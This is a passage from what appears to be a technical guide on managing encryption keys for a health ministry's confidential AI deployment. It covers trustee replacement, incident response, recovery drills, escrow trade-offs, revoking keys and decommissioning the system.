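The ministry has only a few machines to update, so it could change a wrapping key in a day. It should still distribute and test the new key before retiring the old one. Finding every use of the old key may be the hardest part. AWS warns that a disk can run for months or years on a data key held in hardware without calling the key service again. The wrapping key then looks unused, but the disk won't reopen without it. AWS advises disabling an apparently unused key and watching for failures before deleting it.

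Replacing a cooperative trustee is fairly simple. At a new ceremony, the outgoing trustee removes its layer of encryption, the successor adds its own, and the parties test the result. The outgoing trustee then destroys its key and any backups.

If the outgoing trustee has disappeared, nobody else can remove its layer of encryption. The ministry can encrypt its original patient records under a new key and upload them again. It can't do that for the fine-tuned weights, so the plan for replacing their trustee has to work without the missing trustee's help.

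### Investigating an incident

Suppose the ministry notices that a machine requested the records' key 300 times in one night. Either the ministry or the trustee can immediately stop further releases. They must then decide whether to switch the machine off, which would erase its keys but also the evidence in its memory. Cutting its network connections first would preserve some evidence and make it harder to send data out. However, a host that has broken the TEE could still read the memory directly.

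The ministry, developer, trustee and host should each keep their own log and send its fingerprint to the others every day. If one party later deletes an entry, its log will no longer match the fingerprint the others have. Investigators can then use the key inventory to work out which batches the suspect machine could have decrypted.

Engineers will have fewer debugging tools than usual. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's protected mode disables detailed GPU tracing because traces could reveal secrets. A debugging mode restores some of this information, but the ministry's policy is rightly to withhold keys from machines in that mode. Investigators should reproduce the fault on a separate machine using invented patient records.

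### When a key is lost

The IACR annulled its 2025 election after one trustee lost a private key, which made the votes permanently impossible to count. heise online's *WTF* observes that the association seemed to consider collusion between two trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. It adds that the election website showed which trustees had supplied their keys, so the missing one was easy to identify, but only after it was too late to prevent the failure.

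Afterwards the association introduced written procedures and replaced the trustee, according to DIGIT. Written procedures could help the ministry too, since people may go years without using a recovery share and forget where it is or how to use it.

The ministry and the developer should each keep a backup of their own share in a second building, under different staff. The escrow agent's recovery copy is for cases where one of them loses both the share and its backup.

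A recovery drill should test the whole process, because a share in perfect condition is useless if nobody has the device that reads it. Twice a year, the parties could do the following:

1. Choose one main holder to be absent, without telling the others beforehand.
2. Fetch the backups and start a clean TEE.
3. Recover a sample file encrypted under the same top-level key as the fine-tuned weights.
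4. Record how long it took and what failed.
5. Return the backups to their safes and replace any that no longer work.

The sample file lets them test the key without opening the weights. They should also load the real weights from backup inside an approved TEE once a year, because the backup may be damaged even if the key works.

### When a key holder refuses

A lost key may be gone for good. A withheld key still exists, and its holder may be using it as leverage, but the immediate effect on the hospitals can be the same. Camunda's *Key state behavior*, documentation for a business-software service, warns that disabling a customer's key makes the customer's system inaccessible and may freeze it. The system can recover if the customer restores the key, but Camunda can't recover the data if the key is permanently deleted.

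Contracts can prepare for several kinds of refusal:

| Cause | Useful term | How it weakens protection |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Answer within 15 minutes, with a second site on call | Thieves have another site to attack |
| Commercial dispute | Keep approving releases for 90 days while an arbitrator decides | The holder can't stop what it sincerely considers misuse |
| Sanctions | A substitute holder in another country | A different government can put pressure on the substitute |
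| Insolvency | Transfer the share when a court opens proceedings | A forged or disputed court order might release it |

During a payment dispute, the ministry could pay the contested fee to a neutral party, which would give the developer less reason to withhold the key to its weights. The developer should still be able to withhold the key from a machine with a known security flaw. It might invent a flaw to gain leverage, so an independent engineer should have to confirm the problem within a day.

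Sanctions are harder to plan for. If the developer's government forbids it to serve the ministry, a contract can't legally require the developer to do so. A substitute holder might be able to act lawfully, but the sanctions may also cover the weights, so the ministry would need legal advice before using them. The ministry should keep an older or less capable system ready for its hospitals.

If the developer becomes insolvent, a court-appointed administrator may control its share and want to sell the weights to pay creditors. The parties should deposit the recovery copy while the developer is still solvent, and have a lawyer check that the deposit would survive bankruptcy.

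#### The price of a bypass

Every way around a refusal is also a way around the protection. Suppose again that an attacker has a 5% chance each year of compromising any one holder, independently of the others. The ministry and the developer are both needed for the fine-tuned weights:

```
no recovery copy:                     0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

one agent holds a full copy:
  1 - (1 - 0.0025) × (1 - 0.05)                   = 5.2%

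two agents must combine their shares:
  1 - (1 - 0.0025) × (1 - 0.0025)                 = 0.5%
```

Giving one escrow agent a complete copy of the key makes theft about 21 times as likely. Splitting the copy between two agents only doubles the original risk, provided they use different software and administrators, so it seems well worth the extra fee.

The parties can limit the bypass further by writing its conditions into the agreement:

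```
EMERGENCY USE OF THE RECOVERY SHARES
Trigger:     developer silent for 72 hours, or a court
             has opened insolvency proceedings
Who acts:    ministry applies, both agents check
Notice:      all parties and the auditor, immediately
Scope:       one approved program, current weights only
Expiry:      30 days
Afterwards:  new key and new recovery shares
```

The 72-hour wait gives the developer time to expose a false claim. Hospitals cannot go that long without prescribing software, so the ministry needs a manual procedure or another system for those three days. Shortening the wait to an hour would help the hospitals, but an attacker could then trigger the bypass by keeping the developer offline for an hour.

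The approved program has to enforce the expiry date, so a flawed program or a TEE that the host has broken could keep the key after 30 days.

### What withdrawing a key cannot undo

Withdrawing a key doesn't stop a machine that already has the data key. In an example from AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, a customer disables the key that protects a running server's disk, and the server keeps working until someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again.

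The ministry could require its program to renew permission regularly and erase the data key if permission lapses. An eight-hour limit would let a machine keep working through most short outages at the trustee, but the machine could also go on reading records for up to eight hours after the ministry withdrew consent. A ten-minute limit would cut that delay to ten minutes, but a trustee outage of the same length would stop the machines. For ordinary hospital use, a few hours seems reasonable, along with a separate command that tells the program to erase its keys at once. The time limit is still necessary because the host could block that command.

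Withdrawing the key has no effect on plaintext that has already left the TEE. A doctor may have copied an answer into a patient's notes, and a dishonest host may have copied the records from compromised hardware. The ministry can ask people to delete such copies but can't use the key to force them to.

If the ministry destroys the key to the patient records, the fine-tuned weights still reflect the training on those records and may contain details of individual patients. If one patient withdraws consent, the ministry can delete that patient's file, but the surest way to remove its influence on the model is to repeat the fine-tuning from the original weights without it. Adjusting the trained model to remove the file's influence takes less computation, but it is hard to prove that none remains.

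The parties can make the whole fine-tuned model unreadable by destroying every copy of its key, as long as nobody has a plaintext copy of the weights or a running machine that holds the key. They would lose the useful results of training along with the patient data. Before fine-tuning, they should agree on who may keep the model after the contract ends and whether a patient's withdrawal requires retraining.

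### Ending the agreement

The order of the last steps matters:

1. The ministry exports any records or logs that exist only in the data centre, and tests the copies.
2. The parties move the fine-tuned weights to their agreed destination or confirm that nobody will keep them.
3. Every key-release service stops issuing keys.
4. The host shuts down the machines and wipes the disks.
5. The holders destroy their keys, shares and backups before witnesses and sign certificates.

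Cloud services delay key deletion so that customers can reverse a mistake. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, with 30 as the default. The ministry should use the full 30 days, since someone may discover in that time that they still need the key to decrypt an archive.

One uncooperative party need not prevent a clean ending. If the host doesn't wipe its disks, destroying the keys leaves it with useless ciphertext, provided it never obtained a key. If some share holders don't cooperate, the number who must destroy their shares depends on the threshold:

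```
t-of-n rule:  n - t + 1 holders must destroy their shares

2-of-2:  1 holder
2-of-3:  2 holders
3-of-5:  3 holders
```

Under a 2-of-2 rule, the ministry can on its own close the main route to the fine-tuned weights by destroying its share and every backup of it. At least one of the two agents must also close the separate route through the recovery copy. A certificate can't prove that a holder made no secret copy, but if the share never left an HSM that blocks export, witnesses can watch the holder erase or destroy the HSM.
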